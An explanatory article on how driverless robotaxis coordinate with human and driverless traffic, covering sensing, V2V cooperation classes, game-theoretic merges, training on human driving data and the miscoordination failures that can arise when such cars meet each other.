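# How driverless cars communicate and coordinate with each other, and why learning to drive among humans may not prepare them for it

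## How do driverless cars coordinate with other traffic today?

A driverless car is a car whose software does all the driving within a permitted area and set of conditions, with no human ready to take over. Most of those now on public roads are robotaxis, which carry paying or invited riders around a city. The main operators are Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet; Tesla; Zoox, owned by Amazon; and the Chinese company Baidu, whose service is called Apollo Go. All four operate in mixed traffic, where human-driven and driverless vehicles share the road. For now, nearly every vehicle around a driverless car has a person at the wheel. As the fleets grow, driverless cars increasingly meet each other, and they mostly respond with the same equipment and driving behavior they use for other traffic.

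### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually describe the driving software as three steps. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position and a speed. In Waymo's (2020) illustration of this output at a junction in Mountain View, California, coloured boxes mark the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and there is a construction zone ahead. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed three-dimensional map of each place, which staff build before any of the cars drive there.

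Prediction then estimates where each of those objects will be over the next few seconds. Only rarely is there just one plausible outcome, so a typical system keeps several possible futures for each road user and gives each a probability. Planning picks a path and a speed that make progress, obey the law and keep clear of the places where others will probably be. The car repeats the whole loop many times a second, so it can still abandon a lane change it has begun.

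Prediction and planning are hard to separate because the car's own plan changes what it is trying to predict. Whether the driver behind will brake, for example, depends partly on whether the car moves into the gap. Some developers don't separate the two steps. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. In this kind of design, one network turns camera images into driving commands, and any prediction happens inside it. Whether a car uses separate steps or a single network, the rule it follows to turn what it observes into driving actions is called a policy, and it is usually learned.

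### Coordinating without messages

Human drivers settle most conflicts without speaking. Road rules set who has priority in common situations, and drivers signal their moves with indicators and brake lights. They also communicate through position and speed. A driver who drifts towards the lane line and matches the speed of the next lane is about to move over, and a driver in that lane who closes the gap to the car in front is refusing to let them in.

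Driverless cars read and give these signals in the same way whether or not the other car has a driver. In August 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco parking lot woke the neighbours at four in the morning by honking at each other. The software honks when another car gets too close, and the other cars in that lot were also Waymos. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* reports that the company blamed a feature meant to avoid collisions.

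### Watching, calling the operator, and direct radio

People use "communication" between driverless cars to mean three different things. One is watching, as just described, which requires nothing from the other car but fails where a lorry or a building blocks the view.

An operator's link connects its cars with its servers and staff. Waymo (2024) says its staff can view live feeds from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and can rewind the feeds to see how a situation arose. Car and staff mainly exchange questions and answers, for example about an unusual pattern of traffic cones at a construction site. The car also notifies the support team when it detects a collision, according to Waymo's *What to do after a collision*. All of this runs over wireless networks. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society raises the possibility,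 labeled as speculation, that a power cut that took down every wireless connection would have left Waymo's cars with no remote help.

In vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), nearby vehicles send radio messages directly to each other, without going through an operator's servers. V2V is part of V2X, which also includes communication with roadside equipment, pedestrians' devices and networks. V2V can reach a car that is out of sight. It can also connect cars from different companies, which an operator's link normally can't. For example, a Waymo and a Zoox at the same junction don't share a control room.

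All four companies' cars watch other traffic. Uber, which offers Apollo Go rides in Dubai, says that Baidu's car has more than 30 sensors and processes their data on board. *Cooperative Driving Automation* (2023), by the consultancy VSI Labs, describes most driverless deployments as relying exclusively on their own sensors. All four fleets must also have some form of operator's link, since a car with no driver has to receive its next pickup remotely, but only Waymo describes its link in detail.

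There is little public evidence on whether driverless cars use direct V2V. Waymo does not appear to have said publicly whether its cars send each other radio messages. It is unclear whether Tesla's, Zoox's and Baidu's cars do, and the best available evidence concerns whole countries. VSI Labs judged that the American industry was doing little to build cooperation into its tests and pilots, whereas in China the cellular version of V2X was part of most development and early deployment. If that still holds, Baidu is the most likely of the four to use such messages. But the judgment is three years old, names no operator, and comes from a firm that was urging the industry to adopt the technology. Driverless cars can also expect little V2V information from nearby human-driven cars, at least in the United States, where the road safety regulator NHTSA (2023) withdrew its proposal to require V2V in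 new light vehicles.

### One merge, four classes of cooperation

The usual vocabulary for describing the messages cars could exchange comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), which engineers call J3216. It covers machine-to-machine messages that help an automated vehicle drive, and it sorts cooperation into four classes by what the messages do. It doesn't prescribe a particular radio or protocol.

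One merge can illustrate all four. Car M is coming down a ramp towards a main road, and Car L is in the nearest lane of that road. At their current speeds, they will reach the end of the ramp at the same time.

| Class | Message | Effect on the merge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, status-sharing | L broadcasts its position and speed, and the speed of the vehicle in front of it | M can allow for L before its sensors have a clear view of the lane |
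| B, intent-sharing | M announces that it plans to enter ahead of L | L may slow down to make room, or may not |
| C, agreement-seeking | M proposes that L slow down while M enters first; L accepts, refuses or suggests something else | If they agree, both adjust their plans to fit |
| D, prescriptive | Equipment at the ramp directs L to slow down and M to go first | Both do as directed |

FAME, a European glossary project, explains the classes using the 2021 edition of J3216. Its entry *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) sums up Class A as "Here I am, and here is what I see," so a car can pass on what it perceives of others as well as facts about itself. For Class B, *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) gives an example close to the merge above: one automated car shares a planned lane change, and another slows down to keep its distance. The receiver has no duty to respond. An ordinary indicator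 also shares intent, as the same entry acknowledges, but it falls outside the standard because it involves no machine-to-machine message. A message is more useful than an indicator when something hides the light or when the plan is known before the light could show it.

Classes B and C are easy to confuse, because in both a car shares its own plan, but in Class C it may also propose what the other car should do, as FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) states, and the other car needs the authority to agree. Class D involves no negotiation, because it is understood in advance that the receiver will comply with certain commands in certain circumstances. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), those commands can come from a transport authority or from a fleet's own operations centre. The classes are defined by what the messages do, not by which of the three channels the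 information travels through, so a company could in principle direct two of its own cars through a merge over its operator's link, without any direct V2V.

Not every car in mixed traffic can take part in every kind of cooperation. A conventional car with a suitable device can send status and even intent, but the device doesn't control the steering or the brakes, so it can't carry out orders for the driver. The standard also excludes such cars from agreement-seeking. If L has a human driver, it can't take part in the kinds of cooperation in the lower half of the table.

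Standards bodies have worked on merges in more than one of these forms. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) sets out a merge that infrastructure directs, supported by status or agreement messages among the cars, with a test procedure for simulation and test tracks. ETSI (2024), the European telecommunications standards institute, includes lane merging among the uses of agreement-seeking between vehicles. These are concepts to try out, and neither describes what robotaxis do today. (Waymo's cars were not even merging onto freeways in late November 2026: California had banned them from the state's freeways that month and the company had paused all its freeway driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).)

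SAE International says its taxonomy does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. A car must drive competently even if no message arrives or the other car breaks an agreement. Each car therefore still has to rely on watching the other and guessing what it will do.

### A gap wide enough for one

The merge is a small problem in game theory. M and L approach a gap with room for one of them, and each either goes or waits. The table lists each outcome's value to M, then to L, using numbers invented for illustration.

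| | L goes | L waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **M goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **M waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If L and M both go, they collide or brake hard, and if both wait, they delay themselves and everyone behind them. The two good outcomes are the ones in which exactly one car goes. Each is stable, because M does best to wait once L is going and to go once L is waiting. This is a coordination game, in which there is more than one workable outcome and the players have to settle on the same one. (Game theorists also call this version "chicken", or anti-coordination, since the cars have to choose opposite actions.) Being a better driver in the ordinary sense doesn't help, because M can have perfect perception and control and still be unable to predict whether L will go or wait.

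People handle such situations with conventions. A convention is one of several workable rules, such as driving on the left, and it works only if everyone follows it. "The merging car gives way" is one convention, and "whoever is ahead goes first" is another. Problems arise when M follows one and L follows the other.

The example also shows how much a convention is worth. Suppose the cars have no convention, can't tell each other apart by role, and each go with probability *q*. Going is then worth −10*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 − 12*q*, and waiting is worth *q*. The two are equal at *q* = 2/13, about 15%, which is the only shared rate at which neither car can do better by changing its own. At that rate, exactly one car goes in 26% of meetings, both wait in 72%, and both go in a little over 2%. Each car averages about 0.15, whereas under any convention that both follow, even the car that waits gets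 1.

Real merges are easier than this because they last several seconds, and each car can watch the other start to move and respond. The law also settles many of them in advance. But it doesn't cover plenty of everyday driving situations, and in those a policy learned from human driving will tend to pick up whatever conventions the recorded drivers followed.

### How many there are, and how often they meet

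Waymo is by far the largest American operator. In early October 2026, it had over 4,000 driverless vehicles in commercial service in 15 US markets and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to CNBC reporting carried in Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). The California regulator's data allow a partial check on the ride figure. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

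Tesla's fleet is harder to count. On November 17, Texas had 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles registered for driverless operation, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. Tesla's robotaxis in California still have safety drivers, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, so they are not driverless in the sense used here. Tesla has announced a running total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, was unsure whether that includes supervised driving. Tesla's weekly ride count is missing.

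Zoox is much smaller, with about 100 vehicles according to *Llegan a las calles autos sin asiento para el conductor* (La Nación). Its total of more than one million riders is also cumulative. According to Baidu's results, as reported in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Apollo Go covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, which is roughly 2.6 million a week. Some of that distance may not have been driverless, since Baidu (2026) counted only 240 million of the 350 million autonomous kilometres it had claimed by August as fully driverless. Current figures for Apollo Go's fleet and weekly rides are harder to establish.

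If a share *p* of the vehicles on the road are driverless and vehicles mix at random, a driverless car meets another driverless car in a share *p* of its encounters. Among all encounters in traffic, the share between two driverless cars is *p* × *p*, because both vehicles have to be driverless.

| Driverless share *p* | A driverless car's encounters that are with another | All encounters: both driverless | One of each | Both human-driven |
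| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 1.98% | 98.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

An operator that wants to know what its own cars will face should use the share, *p*. Someone studying traffic as a whole should use *p* squared, which starts out tiny and quadruples each time *p* doubles.

The United States has only a few thousand driverless cars among hundreds of millions of cars, so the national *p* is very close to zero. Morgan Stanley thinks China could have one million robotaxis by 2035, The Straits Times reports, but even that would be well under 1% of the country's cars. The share in moving traffic is higher than the share of registered cars, because private cars are parked most of the time and robotaxis aren't, but the average would still be low.

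The weak assumption is that driverless cars mix randomly with other traffic. Suppose that *p* is 20% on half of a city's streets and zero on the other half, with equal traffic on both. The city-wide average is 10%, so the formula predicts that 1% of encounters are between two driverless cars. The true figure is 2%, the average of 4% on one half and zero on the other. A driverless car in that city meets another in 20% of its encounters, twice what the average suggests. In general, the share of driverless pairs equals the square of the average *p* plus the variance of *p* from place to place, so any clustering raises it.

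Actual fleets are heavily clustered. At the start of September, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, together about half its fleet, according to a Bloomberg breakdown cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). The Los Angeles cars shared some 310 square kilometres, or about three cars per square kilometre. Within a city, the cars cluster further on streets where demand for rides is high and around the depots where they wait and charge. Hubbard notes that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Some of that empty driving is presumably to and from the depots, where a Waymo is quite likely to encounter another Waymo.

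## Who else is on the road when a driverless car learns to drive?

A driverless car learns to drive mostly among people, or models of people. Developers train its driving policy on recordings of real traffic, then test it in simulations where the other road users repeat the recorded behavior or imitate it. Some recordings include driverless cars, because operators collect data with their own fleets, but nearly every other vehicle in them has a human driver.

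### Copying a human driver

The simplest training method is behavior cloning, the basic form of imitation learning. Engineers collect pairs of a situation and the action a human driver took in it, then adjust the policy until its own actions come as close as possible to the driver's. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, give the error that training minimizes as

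(1/*N*) Σ ℓ(π(*sᵢ*), *aᵢ*)

where *sᵢ* is one of *N* recorded situations, *aᵢ* is what the driver did, π(*sᵢ*) is what the policy would do, and ℓ is a penalty for the difference. The other drivers appear only inside *sᵢ*, as part of the scene. The formula has no term for what they would have done if the recorded driver had acted differently.

A cloned policy makes small mistakes that take the car into positions the human driver was rarely in. The policy has few examples to copy there, so the mistakes grow. Engineers can, for example, shift the recorded car off its path and train the policy to recover, or let the policy drive and ask an expert to label the right action wherever it ends up. These remedies address the car's own errors, but the drivers around it are still human.

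### Replayed traffic and simulated drivers

The easiest way to test a driving policy is log replay, a simulation in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the official page of a public simulation contest, explains that this is inadequate because the replayed vehicles can't respond when the tested car changes its behavior.

In the merge from the previous section, Car M is on the ramp and Car L is on the main road. Suppose M waited in the recording and L drove on. If a new version of M goes first, the replayed L drives into it, although a human driver might have braked. If L made room in the recording, it does so again even if the new M hesitates. Replay can therefore produce crashes that would not have happened, and it can't show how L would have responded to M's hesitation.

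Simulated agents, modelled road users that react to the tested car, avoid this. Some follow hand-written rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. Others are neural networks fitted to recordings of human traffic. Waymax, Waymo's simulator for researchers, can fill a road with replayed, rule-based or learned vehicles, according to Rahmani and colleagues.

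### Scoring simulated drivers by how human they are

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) introduced the standard test for learned agents, a challenge of the same name. Entrants get one second of recorded movement and a map, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, pedestrian and cyclist in the scene.

Only one future happened, so the scorer measures how probable the simulations make it. For each feature of the traffic, such as speed or distance to the nearest object, the scorer makes a histogram of the 32 simulated values and looks up how probable the recorded value is. A weighted average over the features gives a realism score, where higher is better. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes the target as the likelihood of "logged human trajectories".

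Recent scores are close to the practical ceiling. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained a model on about 487,000 short Waymo scenarios and then used the realism score itself as a reward. It reached 0.7858, first on the leaderboard at the time. In the comparison by Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, the same model is still the best listed, at 0.7855. Traffic in which everything keeps a constant velocity gets 0.3985, and the true recorded future gets 0.8330. The best model has thus covered about 89% of the distance between those two. (Waymo is running no formal contest in 2026, but Waymo's *Challenges* page says the leaderboards remain open.)

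A high score means that the agents resemble the recorded traffic, not that they drive well. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a case where sensor noise made a recorded human car appear to hit the edge of the road, and a policy that avoided the edge scored lower than one that sometimes hit it. A manual review found such cases in about 6% of the validation scenarios, under an earlier version of the scoring. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that an imitation model scored higher than a policy that learned only by driving among copies of itself (0.755 against 0.68), even though the imitation model crashed more often. If real driverless cars drive differently from people, a simulator that modelled them faithfully could score lower as a result.

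Waymo's contest also shows how the field usually handles the one driverless car that is certain to be in each scene, the car that made the recording. Entrants must simulate it too, and the same imitation metrics apply to it as to everyone else. They must also split their model into two factors:

probability of the next scene = π(the Waymo car's next move) × *p*(everyone else's next move)

Both factors depend on everything that has happened so far, but within a time step neither depends on the other. Waymo's reason for the split is that the model of everyone else should, in principle, still work with a new release of the car's software. But if the scene includes a second Waymo running the same software, a new release changes both factors.

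### Generated worlds

The newest simulators generate what the car's sensors would pick up. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a "world model", a network that produces camera and lidar data for scenes that may never have happened. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. One demonstration starts from a real event and continues with generated images as the Waymo car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. Baidu has also launched a model that simulates the road environment for its robotaxis, according to Reuters.

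Such a model is attractive because it can go beyond a company's own driving logs. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that on-road data limits traditional simulators, and that the new model lets the company explore situations its fleet has never directly observed. The extra knowledge comes from Genie 3's training videos, which The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes as a very large and varied set. The simulated scenes include elephants and tornadoes.

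This is a good way to get unusual sights, but it's less clear that it provides unusual drivers. General video contains plenty of human driving and, presumably, very little of two driverless cars negotiating a merge. Rahmani and colleagues warn that a world model can look convincing and still respond wrongly when the tested car does something that isn't in the logs. Waymo could avoid the problem for its own fleet by putting several cars running its current software into one generated scene, but it is unclear whether it does.

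### Same road, different drivers

Let *s* be the current state of the traffic, *a* the action of the car being trained, and *b* the actions of everyone else. Let *F* be the physics, meaning where the vehicles end up given what they all do, and let μ be the other drivers' policies. Then the chance of each next state *s′*, from the car's point of view, is

*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ *F*(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*) × μ(*b* | *s*), summed over every possible *b*.

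A policy trained among people learns to act well under the *P* that human μ produces. If machines replace some of those people, μ changes, and so *P* changes. The same action in the same situation then has different consequences, even though *F*, the road, the weather and the car's sensors are the same.

The merge shows how this can change the right decision. In the previous section's payoffs, if L goes with probability *q*, going is worth 2 − 12*q* to M and waiting is worth *q*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers in L's position go 5% of the time and one company's cars go 20%. Against a human, going is worth 1.4 and waiting 0.05, so M should go. Against one of the company's cars, going is worth −0.4 and waiting 0.2, so M should wait, but a policy that learned from human traffic will go in both cases.

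Engineers call any difference between training and use a distribution shift, and the kind they discuss most often is covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines this as a change in the inputs that leaves the right answer for each input the same. Its example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, when it should still label a pedestrian as a pedestrian. When μ changes, however, the right answer can be different even if the input is identical, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would not flag an ordinary-looking L.

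The two often happen together. Moving to a new city changes both the look of the streets and μ, because local driving habits differ. Operators have expanded to new cities, so they have some experience with other drivers behaving differently, but those drivers are still people.

People may also drive differently around automated cars. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews several small experiments. In one, people left shorter and steadier gaps behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one. In another, people reacted differently only when they could see that the car was automated. So the human part of μ may shift too as fleets grow, and recordings from a few years ago may be out of date even for the human drivers.

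### An experiment on interaction shift

*Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026), from the truck maker TRATON and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measures a related problem in offline reinforcement learning. This method improves a policy towards a reward using only a fixed set of recordings. The usual danger is that the policy drifts towards actions that are rare in the recordings, where estimates of the reward are unreliable. The usual fix is to keep the car's behavior close to the recorded behavior. The paper argues that this is not enough, because a plan can be common in the data and still be a bad match for what the other cars were doing at the time.

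Write *e* for the car's recorded path, *e′* for a new path the policy proposes, and *o* for the recorded movements of everyone else. All probabilities are for the same starting scene. The loss of support from swapping *e* for *e′* splits exactly in two:

log [*p*(*e*, *o*) / *p*(*e′*, *o*)] = log [*p*(*e*) / *p*(*e′*)] + log [*p*(*o* | *e*) / *p*(*o* | *e′*)]

The first term on the right is the shift in the car's own behavior, and the second is what the paper calls interaction distribution shift. Suppose that in recordings of our merge, M waits half the time and goes half the time. L drives on in 90% of the cases where M waits, but in 2% of those where M goes. In one recording, M waited and L drove on, but the policy proposes that M go instead. Going is normal for M, so the own-behavior term is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero. A check on M's behavior alone would therefore accept the plan, even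 though the interaction term is log(0.9/0.02), or about 3.8.

Estimating those probabilities directly would be impractical with dozens of vehicles, so Selim and colleagues train two classifiers to tell recorded paths from proposed ones. One receives only the car's own path, while the other also receives everyone else's. Subtracting one classifier's output from the other's gives the interaction term, and training penalizes plans for which this term is too large.

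The study compared three policies that used the same network and were trained on the same data, roughly 740,000 short stretches of driving from nuPlan, a public benchmark recorded in four cities. Higher scores are better.

| nuPlan test set | Other road users | Behavior cloning | Unconstrained offline RL | With interaction constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Val14 | Replayed | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
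| Val14 | Reacting | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Test14-Hard | Replayed | 78.42 | 78.75 | 78.34 |
| Test14-Hard | Reacting | 68.21 | 70.07 | 72.87 |
| Test14-Random | Replayed | 91.98 | 90.74 | 93.33 |
| Test14-Random | Reacting | 82.71 | 83.02 | 86.34 |

All three policies do worse when the other road users react. The constraint helps in five of the six rows, most clearly on Test14-Random with reacting traffic. On Val14 with reacting traffic, the gain is under one point, while each score varies by about two points across the ten training snapshots used to calculate it. Those snapshots aren't independent training runs, so it's hard to know how much a rerun would change the table.

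Results on InterPlan, a benchmark of harder interactions, are more mixed. The new policy scored 62.7 overall, against 61.82 for the best earlier planner in the comparison. It was clearly better with jaywalkers (51.1 against 43.57) and much worse at nudging around obstacles (51.8 against 72.96). The policy also drove a full-size truck on a snowy test track, with other vehicles overtaking or driving ahead, but the paper describes that evidence as qualitative and gives no scores.

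Selim and colleagues keep the other drivers as they were recorded and ask whether the car's new plan fits. Replacing those drivers with machines is a different shift, because it changes *p*(*o* | *e*) itself. A plan that fits the old recordings perfectly, with an interaction term of zero, could then be the wrong plan. The paper does establish that familiar behavior by the car doesn't guarantee a familiar interaction, and that training can take account of this. With enough recordings of driverless cars meeting each other, the same kind of ratio could compare how people and machines respond to the same move. That would measure the shift from human to machine drivers, which the paper doesn't attempt.

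### Do researchers model driverless cars as different?

In their April 2026 survey of AI methods for simulating mixed traffic, Rahmani and colleagues were surprised by how few represent the mix of human-driven and driverless cars. Most either model everyone as human-like or concentrate on planning for one automated car. The biggest gap they find is co-adaptation, in which people adjust to driverless cars as they meet more of them and the cars adjust in turn. They add that nobody has large-scale data following these interactions over time at different proportions of driverless cars.

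The survey's "few" is an expert judgment, not a count. The survey is explicitly not a systematic review. It covers 7 to 15 representative papers for each category of method, chosen partly by how often they are cited, which could easily leave out recent or specialized work on driverless cars meeting each other. It also excludes vehicle-to-everything communication and real-world deployment. Because it covers published research, it can't show what Waymo or Baidu do in private.

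Their list of 18 simulation tools does support the claim. The background vehicles in these tools replay logs, follow rules or scripts, or are controlled by learned policies. No entry lists driverless cars as a separate kind of background vehicle, though users of several tools could add them.

Work since April has started to fill the gap. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a method for generating simulated situations in which driverless cars have to deal with one another. *DRIFT* (2026) simulates traffic in which anywhere from 0% to 100% of the cars are driverless, and gives the driverless cars their own behavior. But the public recordings it uses have no separate category for driverless cars, so it models them by adjusting the parameters of a human driver model. It is not known whether the resulting behavior resembles that of any company's actual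 cars.

### Does retraining take care of it?

The best reply to this is that the change is slow enough for companies to keep up. Fleets grow over months and years, and the cars' recordings already include encounters with other cars from the same fleet. Each time an operator retrains its driving policy, the recordings include slightly more driverless traffic, so the training data never falls far behind what is on the road.

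Some evidence suggests that traffic changes slowly. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell one week's driving from another's in the same region. It was right 53.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A policy trained on last week's traffic would probably still work this week. But the cars recording the data ran the same software version in both weeks, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a software update. None of the four big operators appears to have said how often it retrains or how much weight it gives to encounters with its own cars.

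The reply is convincing for ordinary encounters within one fleet. An operator records these more than any other driverless encounters, because its cars share streets and depots. It has recordings from both cars, so it can see what each was planning. It also has the software, so it can test a new release against copies of itself before any customer's car receives it.

More data doesn't automatically produce the right behavior, because behavior cloning copies whatever the recordings contain. If two cars from the same fleet hesitate at a merge for ten seconds, or honk at each other in a parking lot, cloning those encounters teaches the policy to do the same. The operator has to notice that the encounter went badly and either leave it out of the training data or train the policy with a reward instead.

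Averaging can also hide the problem. In the merge example, M should go when L is a human and wait when L is a machine. If M can't tell which it is facing, its best single rule is to go unless machines make up more than about 69% of the Ls it meets. Retraining on data in which a quarter of the Ls are machines would leave that rule unchanged, and M would keep getting the machine encounters wrong. The policy needs information about which cars are driverless. A camera may be able to identify a robotaxi by its roof sensors, but Waymo's contest, for instance, represents vehicles as moving boxes, with no separate type for driverless ones.

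Other companies' cars are harder to train for than an operator's own. The operator meets them less often, records only its own side of each encounter, and has no copy of their software. The other companies are also retraining their cars. Suppose that two companies' cars both tend to wait at merges. Each company's recordings show the other's cars waiting, so each trains its cars to go, and after the next update both go. The new recordings show the other's cars going, so each company trains its cars to wait, and the cycle can start again. Retraining on accurate, recent data therefore won't necessarily bring two fleets to the same convention. The example is simplified, because real companies don't update at the same time and their cars can still brake when they see the other one moving.

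Even if the number of driverless cars grows slowly, a software update can change how thousands of them behave within days. The operator releasing the update can prepare for it, but its competitors will learn about it on the road unless somebody tells them first.

Scenes crowded with driverless cars are rare in the training data. If one vehicle in ten were driverless and they mixed at random, all four of a car's nearest neighbours would be driverless one time in 10,000. Clustering makes this more common, but a policy can still train on many encounters with a single other driverless car and few with a dozen at once. An operator can simulate crowded scenes instead. That should work reasonably well for its own cars, but if other companies' cars are also on the street, the operator has to guess how those cars will drive.

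## What can go wrong when two cars that drive well among humans meet each other?

Two driverless cars at a merge have nearly the same goal because, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, both would lose far more in a collision than either could gain by getting slightly ahead. They call it miscoordination when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions.

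When two driverless cars meet, things can go wrong in four ways. Each car may wait for the other. Each may misread the other by treating it as a human driver. The cars may follow rules that work well separately but conflict when they meet. Identical cars may also make the same mistake at the same moment. A single encounter can involve more than one of these problems, but each arises under different conditions.

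### Both cars wait

The University of Maryland's *Algorithm helps autonomous vehicles navigate common tricky traffic situations* describes how, when two drivers reach a four-way junction with no signals at the same time, sometimes both go and sometimes both wait. People have this problem too, but a very cautious car can still do well among them because the human usually goes.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Time passes in rounds, and in each round each car independently goes or waits. If exactly one goes, the encounter is over. If both go, they brake and try again. The cautious car goes with probability 0.05, because the people it meets go with probability 0.8. With a human, the chance that exactly one goes is

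0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.77

so the encounter takes 1/0.77, or about 1.3 rounds on average. With the car's twin, the chance is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the average is about 10.5 rounds.

| Pair | Exactly one goes | Both go | Both wait | Average rounds | Encounters in which both go at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious car and human | 77% | 4% | 19% | 1.3 | 4.9% |
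| Cautious car and its twin | 9.5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 10.5 | 2.6% |
| Two cars tossing fair coins | 50% | 25% | 25% | 2 | 33% |
| Two cars with an agreed tie-break | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0% |

The twins are safer, but they keep waiting for each other. If a round lasts two seconds, they take 21 seconds on average to settle who goes first, and 14% of pairs are still stuck after 20 rounds. The chance that both go falls by a factor of 16 in any single round, but only by about half over the whole encounter, because the encounter lasts much longer.

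Better prediction doesn't solve this by itself. With the payoffs from the first section, a car that correctly predicts that an identical car will be cautious should go. If the other car makes the same calculation, they both go.

Randomness helps up to a point. If both cars go with probability *g*, exactly one goes with probability 2*g*(1 − *g*), which is never more than one half. Identical cars that choose independently in this way therefore need at least two rounds on average. Tossing a fair coin achieves that average, but in a third of encounters both cars go at the same time at least once. A car could instead become more likely to go the longer it waits. If the two cars switch to tossing coins after five rounds, the average falls to 5.4 rounds, but both go at the same time at least once in 21% of encounters. An agreed tie-break, such as "the car on the right goes first", resolves the encounter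 in one round.

So two cars keep yielding to each other only when both have learned caution from bolder drivers, no rule gives either one priority, and they have no good way to break the tie. The illustration exaggerates the problem, because each real car can detect when the other starts to move. Its 0.8 chance of going also applies to people meeting a cautious car, not to people meeting each other. If two people each went 80% of the time, both would go in 64% of rounds.

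Robotaxis have had standoffs on real streets, but researchers were slow to study the problem. *STCLocker* (2025) claims to be the first study of how well automated driving systems cooperate. It presents a tool that searches simulated traffic for groups of automated vehicles that are all waiting for one another.

### A machine mistaken for a person

A prediction model trained on human traffic predicts what other cars will do as if people were driving them. When the other car is driverless, the model can misestimate the chance that it will go, as in the previous section, and can also misinterpret what it does.

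Suppose that Car M is on a ramp and sees Car L slow down in the main lane. Human drivers in L's position let M in 30% of the time. They slow down visibly in 90% of the cases where they are letting M in, and in 5% of the cases where they aren't. When M sees a human slow down, the chance that it has been offered the gap is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 89%

Suppose instead that L is a driverless car that lets M in just as often but also slows down half the time when it isn't yielding, because it slows whenever M's path is uncertain. The chance that L is yielding when it slows falls to 44%. M still puts it at 89%, so it moves into gaps that L is about to close. These numbers are also invented, and it isn't publicly known how readily any company's cars slow down like this.

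For this to happen, M's software must treat L like any other car, L must behave differently from a human at the moment that matters, and there must be too little time to correct the mistake. The last condition is often not met. If M begins to move and L brakes within a fraction of a second, the only result is some discomfort. M can also err on the side of caution, waiting because it mistakes L for a hesitant human when L is a machine that would have let it in.

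### Two good rules that clash

Sometimes each car follows a good rule, but the rules are different. This can happen only when more than one rule would work, the cars have settled on different ones, and no law, sign or message determines which one to use.

In an experiment in Hammond and colleagues' report (Case Study 1), two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, controlled cars on a two-lane road as an emergency vehicle approached from behind. The experimenters fine-tuned one copy on American rules, which they described as yielding to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which they described as yielding to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples as questions and answers, and people reviewed them.

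In each run, another model, GPT-4 Vision, described a simulated road scene in words. Each driving model read the description and chose an action, such as moving to the right lane or maintaining speed. A run counted as a failure if the two choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The pair with opposite rules failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for unspecialized GPT-3.5 models.

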